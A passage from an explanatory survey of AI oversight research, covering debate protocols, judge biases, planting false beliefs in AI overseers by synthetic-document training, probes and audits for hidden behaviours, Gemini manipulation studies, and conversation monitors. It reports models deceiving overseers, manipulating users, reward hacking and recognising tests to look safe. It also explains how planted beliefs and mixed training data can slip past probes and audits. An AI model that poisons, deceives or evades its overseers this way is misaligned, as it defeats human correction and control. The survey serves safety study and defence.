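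*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the debater who made it loses, or picks a subclaim to check. In the paper's example, an AI researcher argues that a modelling assumption is sound because two-thirds of published papers support it. If the truth is half or fewer, at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed as supporting it. That is at least a quarter of the listed papers, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and ten independent checks have at least a 94% chance. But if the researcher claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry could reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50. The new rule lets the opponent win by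 pointing this out.

Checking takes more work when each paper's support depends on further subclaims. With a one-in-four chance of success at each of three levels, a single run catches the lie one time in 64, and it takes about 190 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it. That is still far less work than examining every branch, which would take almost a million checks if each claim had 99 parts. Li and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions about human judgment, no other protocol can do fundamentally better.

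Both proofs assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge failed to do this when it accepted invented quotations that it could have checked against the solution it had been given. A debater doesn't need a convoluted argument to mislead such a judge.

### AI and human overseers compared

Human judges of debates are also open to influence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's speeches, for instance by adding jargon, padding or fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of participants identified which side was biased, and these participants sided with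 it less often than the rest (48% compared with 63%). The researchers kept only alterations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so some of the same rhetoric probably works on both kinds of overseer.

People in this study were also more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63% compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the comparison is between one pair of stories and another. The truth may have been easier to see in the pair where the truthful side spoke first.

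An overseer could check whether the order of the arguments affects an AI judge's verdict by running the judge twice from a fresh start, with the sides in opposite orders, and accepting the verdict only if the two runs agree. This wouldn't work with a human judge, who would remember the case from the first reading. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, the check would have sent about 17% of GPT-5.1's verdicts and 58% of GPT-5-nano's to another reviewer. It takes only one extra run per case and can show that a judge is unfit for the task.

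The same verdict in both runs rules out only an effect of order. DeepSeek-chat would pass this check most of the time while still favouring the better advocate. Detecting that bias requires the debaters to swap positions and argue the case again. If the same debater wins from both sides, the judge is probably following the debater rather than the evidence. Swapping positions doesn't catch a falsehood that is persuasive whoever defends it, or a fact that neither debater mentions.

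Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, but if two of them always err together, it is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single judge. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had three models check solutions to science problems for cases where a shortcut led to the right answer. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions and largely agreed on which, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. All three tended to miss shortcuts in problems they could not solve themselves. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the three best small judges it tested made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers, which benefits an agent seeking approval.

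Carro and colleagues' panels show the same problem. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. Panels of seven drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64%. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels, but gave up wrong answers more often in the mixed panels. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no clear difference.

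Human reviewers vary more, as the two law graduates did, so each one is less predictable, but they are also harder to fool as a group. An agent that finds an argument that fools one copy of an AI judge can expect it to fool every other copy, whereas it would have to persuade each human reviewer separately.

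## False beliefs planted in a model by training

Someone who controls part of an AI overseer's training data can change what it believes long before any agent submits work, and every copy of the overseer then shares the error. An argument can fool the overseer only if the overseer receives it. Propaganda can also spread false beliefs among people, but it can't give a thousand reviewers the same specific false belief overnight and leave the rest of their knowledge largely intact.

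The best-studied way to plant a false belief in a model is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a working model further on generated text. Researchers describe a world in which some claim is true, then have a language model write thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They train the target model to predict this text, much as it was first trained to predict web pages. The documents treat the claim as established fact and contain no instruction to believe it, but after training the model often answers as if the claim were true.

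Researchers developed the method for safety work, where it can overwrite dangerous knowledge with harmless errors or create test models with known false beliefs about their own situation. Højmark and colleagues used it to give copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used documents about a developer's written specification for a model to shape the values the model learned in later training.

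Another purpose is to expose models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. Such a model may dismiss a notice that monitoring is off as a trap. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that made these notices credible. In one test, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant instructed to put sales above honesty, but only when nobody would read the conversation. When told that monitoring was off, the model hid unfavourable terms from customers 11% of the time before the training and 90% afterwards. Without the notice, the training changed its behaviour little. The researchers had to instruct the model to behave this way because none of the 13 open models they examined did so without instructions.

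Critics object that planting falsehoods undermines training as a way to teach models, and that models may come to distrust true training data too. Some researchers who use the method recommend telling the model that its training included falsehoods, without saying which.

### How deep a planted belief goes

A model can repeat a claim without relying on it. So in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured belief depth, which is how much a planted claim behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They tested whether the model used the claim in distantly related contexts, maintained it when challenged, and represented it internally in a similar way to genuine knowledge.

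One of their 24 false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use the claim in distant contexts, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment costs. To challenge the model, they told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

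The researchers compared three methods, mostly on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a prompt, the most effective of 20 that a model wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second, AlphaEdit, directly alters the weights associated with particular facts. The third was training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The prompted model used the false claims in its work but often gave them up under pressure. AlphaEdit tended to teach one aspect of a claim without the rest. Only document training produced beliefs that usually passed both kinds of test, and the trained model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent with details from the documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, thinking for longer made almost no difference. Once the model settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed that answer, like the entrenched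 models that He and colleagues studied.

A false belief planted in a judge weakens debate as a safeguard, because the judge may hold on to it even when the opposing debater is right and explains why.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A likely explanation is that the documents changed the model's answers to direct questions without removing all its other knowledge of gravity, and the request to look for errors brought that knowledge back. An auditor can therefore ask about the same claim in several ways and look for contradictions.

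### Looking for the belief inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. For a list of activations h, a truth probe calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Here w contains one weight for each activation, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and c is a constant. Researchers choose w and c so that the formula gives high values for statements they know are true and low values for ones they know are false, then apply it to new statements.

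Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general knowledge questions. In models trained on documents asserting a false claim, the probe usually classified that claim as true and the real fact as false. It did the same when a convincing prompt was used instead of training, even though the prompted model often dropped the claim when challenged. An ordinary truth probe therefore can't show that someone planted a belief, or even that the belief will last.

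The researchers used a stricter probe to separate planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Including true planted claims kept the probe from simply learning to recognise planted material. The table shows the results for document-trained beliefs.

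| Kind of false claim | Example | Belief under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all |
| Earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Caught |
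| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fragile | Caught |

It makes sense that probes miss some planted beliefs, because a probe measures what the model represents as true, and the planted documents may be the model's only information about a recent event.

Even when the probe correctly flags a planted claim, the model might fully believe it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference. That is no problem for an auditor who only wants to know whether someone planted the claim, but an attacker could write blander documents to avoid detection. To train such a probe, the auditor also needs claims that are known to be planted, and could get them by planting some in a copy of the overseer.

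### Belief or role-play

A model that is only pretending to hold a belief may also give the answers that these tests count as belief. One researcher told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar, when in fact the sugar helps preserve it. The model scored 100% on four earlier belief measures, which used multiple-choice and open questions. It scored about as well when the prompt also stated the true fact or said that the model's training had included something false. Passing these tests therefore can't show that document training does more than teach a model to pretend.

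The same researcher then looked for a belief that a model would refuse to act on if it were only pretending to hold it. They trained the model on documents claiming that bleach is a good sports drink, and posed as users who were about to drink it undiluted. A model that believed the claim should encourage them, while one that was pretending should follow its safety training instead. No version gave harmful answers often, and the version told to pretend gave the most, at about 20%. The test was inconclusive because the document-trained model had barely learned the claim. The assumption that a pretending model would avoid harmful answers is also doubtful, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has given them in scenarios that its own reasoning described as fictional. A fairer test would plant a claim that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination, such as that uranium is lighter than air,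 and then check whether the model says it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

Tests can at least distinguish how strongly a model is committed to a claim. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They wrote a false claim from the figure's era as the model's own statement, then replied that many experts disagree. They also checked whether the model relied on such claims in later reasoning. For comparison, they used a model that had become broadly misaligned from training on narrow harmful examples. On their probe scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

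| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the figure's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful examples | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Simple imitation is easy to tell apart from deeper character training and training on harmful examples. The latter two produced similar behaviour, but the harmful examples moved the probe score more than twice as far. The comparison is rough because the last row uses different claims, and its probe figure comes from the kind that moved most. Prompts that only described a character barely changed the probe scores either, unlike the prompts in Slocum and colleagues' study, which argued for a specific claim.

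Probes can also track something that merely tends to accompany truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers followed the same character description. Three further tests separated truth from likelihood, from the character's beliefs and from obedience to instructions. In one case, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to choose between a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed them all after training on simple facts that included answers that conflicted with instructions.

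*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related flaw in probes fitted only on tasks that call for honest answers. In those tasks the true answer is always the expected one, so the probe may learn to recognise either. On tasks that called for lying, such probes ranked almost every pair of answers the wrong way round, while probes fitted on both kinds of task ranked every pair correctly.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss a planted belief that an overseer sincerely holds, because it detects only gaps between what a model says and what it believes. An overseer that only pretends to hold the belief may have such a gap, but it will approve the same faulty work until the gap is detected.

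### Audits of models with hidden training

An auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recreated this problem with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

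Ordinary questioning succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58%. In this tool, a helper model writes many fragments of text, which the audited model then continues outside the usual chat format. The tool succeeded in 83–87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary questioning by more than about two percentage points.

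One of the hidden behaviours resembles that of a biased overseer. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered this bias. When the investigator could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both versions had the weaker training against confession.

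An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can do better. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of the earlier and later versions on the first few words of unrelated web text. The average difference gave clues to the subject of the training. An AI investigator given this information identified the general subject for 91% of 33 models, 20 of which had planted false facts. An investigator that could only chat with the two versions identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

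However, the trace largely disappeared when the training data included unrelated text. With equal amounts of planted and ordinary text, the investigators could no longer reliably name even the subject of the planted text. Slocum and colleagues used this same mixture because, without it, their models brought up the planted claim in unrelated conversations. Mixing in ordinary text to make a planted belief less noticeable to users may therefore also hide it from this kind of audit. The mixing experiments used much smaller models, and mixing sometimes weakened the planted belief.

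In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They trained the model briefly on blatant examples of the behaviour and let only a small share of the usual weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly. They then divided the model's score for the behaviour by its score after training without that limit.

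In a large search, other researchers had found that the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, but they had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. To use the method, an auditor has to guess the behaviour but doesn't need the prompt that triggers it. Kane and colleagues tested behaviours rather than factual beliefs, and have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

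### What an auditor of an overseer would miss

Suppose an AI overseer reviews software, and someone has planted the belief that last month's release of a code library fixed a known security flaw. The claim is recent, dull and plausible, and the stricter probe missed every planted belief of that kind. The belief affects the overseer's verdicts only when a submission uses that library, so an audit that never mentions the library would probably miss it. Training had a similarly selective effect on Haroen and colleagues' models, whose responses changed little for notices that the documents had not covered.

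A belief that all encryption is unnecessary would be much easier to catch, because it conflicts with much of the overseer's other knowledge and would affect many of its verdicts. An attacker therefore has little reason to plant such a crude belief.

Anyone who asks the overseer about the library and then reads the release notes will discover that the plausible claim is false, without looking inside the model. But they have to know what to ask. An organisation could have the overseer list the facts that each approval depends on, and check a sample of them against current sources. The list may be incomplete, but it narrows the search from everything the model believes to the facts it uses.

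Comparing the overseer with a second one trained differently can help identify the right question to ask. If the planted belief changes one verdict in 500, comparing their verdicts on 1,500 submissions has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. If they also disagree on 10% of submissions for ordinary reasons, that case will be among about 150 others. Sorting the disagreements by subject would help, since several about the same library would stand out. The comparison depends on the second overseer not sharing the contaminated data. Two companies' models may both have learned a falsehood spread across the public web, and two versions finetuned from one contaminated model would both inherit its error.

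Controlling the training data could keep the belief out of the model. Developers can realistically record the source of every document in the later, smaller stages of training, but not of all the web text in the first stage. Tens of thousands of new documents that agree about one library should attract attention. Removing near-duplicates won't catch them, though, because Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents plant beliefs more effectively than paraphrases.

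Screening for examples of bad behaviour isn't enough either. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents that only discussed whether Claude exploits faulty rewards could make a model do so more or less often. Text can also influence a model in ways a reader can't detect. Willison (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describes an experiment in which a model that loved owls continued lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a copy of GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal, whereas the original had named the dolphin. The record therefore has to include which model generated each document, and an overseer should not learn from text written by the agents it will later judge.

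## Tests for manipulation before a model is released

A model may manipulate people even if nobody has tampered with its training data, so some developers test for manipulation before a release. In the most detailed public example, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments. These covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

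### How the experiments worked

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't.

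About a third of the participants then read information cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini for at least five turns. In both chat groups, Gemini was secretly instructed to move the participant toward one side. It was told to use manipulative tactics in one group ("explicit steering") but not in the other ("non-explicit steering"). The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments measure the effect of a chat compared with one-sided reading, not compared with reading nothing.

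Each participant counted toward one of two belief measures. People who started neutral or on the favoured side "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs discard a lot of information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a much larger move from 10 to 45 does not.

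The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views. Policy participants could sign a petition or donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. Finance participants could stake an extra £1 on their chosen investments, believing that it might double or halve. Health participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

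The paper reports its effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. If 50 out of 100 people in the chat group change their minds, the odds are 50/50, or 1. If 20 out of 100 people in the card group do, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 1/0.25 = 4, even though the chat group was only 2.5 times as likely to change their minds. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the cards had the larger effect.

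### Results by subject and country

The table gives the share of people with each outcome, with the odds ratio relative to the cards in brackets.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: staked the extra money | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
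| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini changed beliefs more than it changed spending. It had a clear effect on what participants did with their money only in finance, and the small differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. But in policy, participants who had chatted with Gemini were more likely to sign a petition, which cost them nothing.

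By contrast, in health, Gemini strengthened people's preferences less often than the cards did when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics made it a duller conversation partner. Participants in this group rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

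*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a company summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health. That ranking depends partly on the cards used as the control. With manipulative tactics, Gemini strengthened beliefs in 59% of the relevant health participants and 49% of those in finance. The odds ratio is far higher in finance because the finance cards hardly worked. A developer could therefore make a model look safer by choosing a more persuasive control.

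Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US results were usually similar. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act. These comparisons combine participants who read cards with those who chatted, so the differences may reflect how people in each country respond to such studies in general. They are still a good reason not to assume that a model tested on British volunteers will have the same effect elsewhere.

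### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues in Gemini's messages:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception

An AI grader read every response from the policy experiments and marked any cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the instructions asked Gemini to use manipulative tactics, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal.

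Giving Gemini a hidden goal encourages manipulation, so to get an estimate closer to ordinary use, the researchers simulated conversations in which another model played the participant. The grader found cues in 1.9% of responses when Gemini was told only to help the user decide, 22.3% with a hidden goal, and 64.5% with tactics. The last two rates are more than double those from conversations with real people, so tests with simulated users may misestimate how often a model would manipulate real ones.

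The grader's accuracy depends on how clear the cases are. On examples that outside experts had labelled as clearly containing or clearly lacking a cue, it was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the real cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. On a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version of the grader had flagged, its accuracy fell to 57.3% when judged against the labels of two human raters, and 69.9% of its flags were correct.

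The human labels may be partly to blame. In a small follow-up, experts agreed more with the grader (0.15) than with the lay raters (−0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the grader has captured a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people have. But a score of 0.15 is weak support for that, and it suggests that experts and the grader often disagree about borderline cases too. The 1.9% rate is more reassuring, since it shows that the grader rarely flags ordinary helpful answers.

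The policy results show most clearly that the frequency of manipulative cues is a poor guide to influence. Asking the model to use manipulative tactics more than tripled the share of responses with cues, but beliefs changed about as often as without the request. None of the differences between the two chat groups was statistically significant. The tactics did increase influence on some measures in the other experiments, strengthening more beliefs in finance and reversing more in health. The researchers did not count cues in those experiments because they had checked the grader only on policy conversations.

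Participants changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. This doesn't show that appealing to guilt made Gemini less persuasive, because it may have done so when participants were already resisting. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

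A detector that counts cues would therefore rate the version with only a hidden goal as much less manipulative, even though that version changed policy views almost as effectively. The grader found no cues in more than nine in ten of its responses. Some of its influence probably came from legitimate argument. But none of the eight cues covers the selective use of true facts, which Costello and colleagues found could promote conspiracy theories even when a model had to be accurate. Counting cues is therefore a better test of whether a model pressures people than of whether it can change their minds.

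### From test results to a release decision

Google DeepMind has used a smaller version of these experiments to help decide whether to release a model. Its rules for severe risks define "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In September 2025, it added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that one could reasonably expect severe additional harm. A lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model gets there. When asked how the company was limiting the danger, a representative pointed to new tests, including some with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

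Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures, but it was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stayed well below the alert threshold. It used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help. The company relied mainly on the efficacy results, concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and judged it acceptable to release.

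Because cues predict success poorly, it makes sense to base a judgment about severe harm on efficacy. But the comparison with the earlier model was too small to rule out a moderate increase in efficacy. If the 421 people were split evenly between two models and about half of each group changed their minds, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points either way. It would be wider for strengthened or flipped beliefs, which apply to only part of each group. Several moderate increases in a row could each go unnoticed. Comparing each model with the cards protects against this better, provided the cards stay the same. The increase in cues led only to a commitment to keep monitoring and to explore further safeguards.

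Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the manipulation level exploratory and treats it as a risk of misuse, meaning that someone deliberately uses the model to cause harm. The company recommends only moderate security for model weights at this level because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. The update also added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, including weapons and misaligned models, but not for manipulation. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticizes the framework for still depending on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

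Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives manipulation about 15 pages, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes a section on testing by independent groups. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

OpenAI included persuasion among the risks in its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, then removed it in April 2025, leaving the problem to its usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that researchers did not yet understand persuasion well enough for the company to make commitments about it. Its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, have since included alignment tests for deception and sycophancy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is closer to Google's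 approach because it assesses harmful manipulation alongside cybersecurity and weapons.

A capability test like Google's can show that a model would be dangerously persuasive if someone misused it, while an alignment test is more likely to show that a model misleads people when nobody asked it to.

### European rules

The EU regulates manipulation through a ban in its Artificial Intelligence Act and a voluntary code for developers. Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts, or aims to distort, someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

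Article 5 requires both a prohibited kind of influence and actual or likely harm, although Akbulut and colleagues describe it as defining manipulation mainly by its outcome. Suppose a chatbot uses guilt to keep someone talking for ten more minutes. A process test would count this as manipulation, but Article 5 probably wouldn't apply because the harm is too small. Honest but mistaken advice that costs someone their savings does significant harm, but Article 5 wouldn't cover it because the adviser used no prohibited technique.

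The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to assess risks in advance. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other three also appear in a sample framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The manipulation risk covers strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. These decision-makers could include a person who decides whether an AI system may act.

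Both rules are hard to test directly before release, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm or run a trial on a whole population. Small effects also matter because the code focuses on large populations. A one-percentage-point change is trivial in a study of 610 people but would affect 100,000 people in a population of ten million. Akbulut and colleagues therefore treat small, harmless changes in spending as a sign of what could happen when the stakes are higher.

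That inference could be wrong in either direction. People may be more careful with their savings than with a £1 bonus, but they may be easier to influence when they are frightened or lonely. King says Google is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents. The published experiments used single text conversations with ordinary volunteers, so they leave out some situations in which manipulation would probably do the most damage.

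### Models that may recognise a test

A low rate of manipulation in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests harder for models to recognise. Their automated system, ESRRSim, wrote more than 1,000 scenarios in which a model might gain something by deceiving people, cheating or avoiding control. The prompts never use words such as "test" or "benchmark". They give the model a role in a plausible task and let it decide what to do without a list of options.

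A grader then applies two checklists written for that scenario. One covers the model's answer, and the other covers its written reasoning, which may contain a plan that the model conceals in its answer. The scenarios are complicated enough that the model has to reason to solve them. Kumarage and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that written reasoning is more faithful when a task can't be done without it.

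The grader detected risky behaviour in 14% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, across 11 models with downloadable weights. Newer generations of some models did much better than older ones. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that the newer models may increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and adapt their behaviour. The newer models may also be safer, and evaluators can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. They could run the same scenario with more and fewer signs of a test and see whether the behaviour changes. They could also use documents to convince a copy of the model that nobody is watching, as Haroen and colleagues did.

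A model that recognised a test and wanted to look harmless could lower both of Google's measures. It could lower its measured propensity by avoiding manipulative cues when it has a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. When instructed to manipulate, it would have less reason to avoid those tactics, because using them reveals little about what it would do unprompted. It could still lower its measured efficacy by arguing badly on purpose. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a subsection on recognising tests and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks, but no such subsection on manipulation.

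### Tests of influence on AI overseers

The experiments with human participants don't show whether a model could persuade an AI overseer to approve bad work. ESRRSim comes closer to testing this. Its taxonomy has seven risk categories: deception, reward hacking, gaming evaluations, subverting control measures, sabotaging research, influence operations, and manipulating successor systems. Influencing an AI overseer could fall under several of these. For example, deception includes misleading evaluators, and some scenarios give a model the chance to form a coalition with other agents against oversight.

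However, ESRRSim grades what the model writes and how it reasons. It doesn't pass the model's message to a working overseer to see whether the verdict changes. It can therefore measure how often a model tries to mislead an overseer in these scenarios, but not how often it would succeed.

Google's framework has a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns models that might get around human control. In one test, the model works as a customer support agent and can finish more tasks by breaking the rules. Another system checks it occasionally and penalises violations, so the best strategy is to learn when it can break the rules without being caught. This tests whether the model can avoid a check, not whether it can persuade the checker, and the framework sets no threshold for persuading an AI overseer.

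The gap already matters for how developers interpret their results. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Among other things, they tested whether it would deceive users or developers about its own actions. Google DeepMind concluded that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model passed only one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. That argument is sensible if the model has to outwit a competent overseer, but much weaker if the overseer tends to believe whatever the model reports, since deceiving it would then take little skill.

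A developer could fill this gap by adapting the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues. An AI overseer would review the same pieces of work, some sound and some faulty, with one of three accompanying messages: a plain summary, a message from a model with a hidden goal of winning approval, or a message from a model with that goal and instructions to manipulate. The main measure would be how much the overseer's approval rate for faulty work changed. The developer would also need to check that the overseer still approved sound work, because one that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues' experiment with AI reviewers is a good starting point, but each group should have the same number of chances to win approval.

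Such a test would avoid the ethical limits on human experiments, because it could use faulty work that is actually dangerous, as long as the work stayed in an isolated environment. It would also be far more precise, since with 5,000 independent pieces of work in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about two percentage points. But all those reviews would come from a single overseer, and the earlier experiments found large differences between AI judges. The developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each overseer it planned to use, and again whenever it updated one.

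## Trials of warnings and monitors during a conversation

A developer's tests before release can't protect people from a model that someone else has retrained. A monitor that reads each conversation as it happens needs only the text, so it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor with 120 people. The "warden" is a second language model that follows the conversation and can privately advise the user.

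### A second model that advises the user

Each participant made four decisions with help from an AI system: which of two candidates to hire, which files a coding assistant could open, which of two strategies to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI pursued a hidden goal, such as gaining access to the user's whole home directory or selling a fund that paid the broker a high fee. In the other two, it gave honest help. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations and others had none. After each message from the AI, the warden stayed silent or sent a short warning with one concrete piece of advice. It had no access to the AI's private reasoning and couldn't block its messages.

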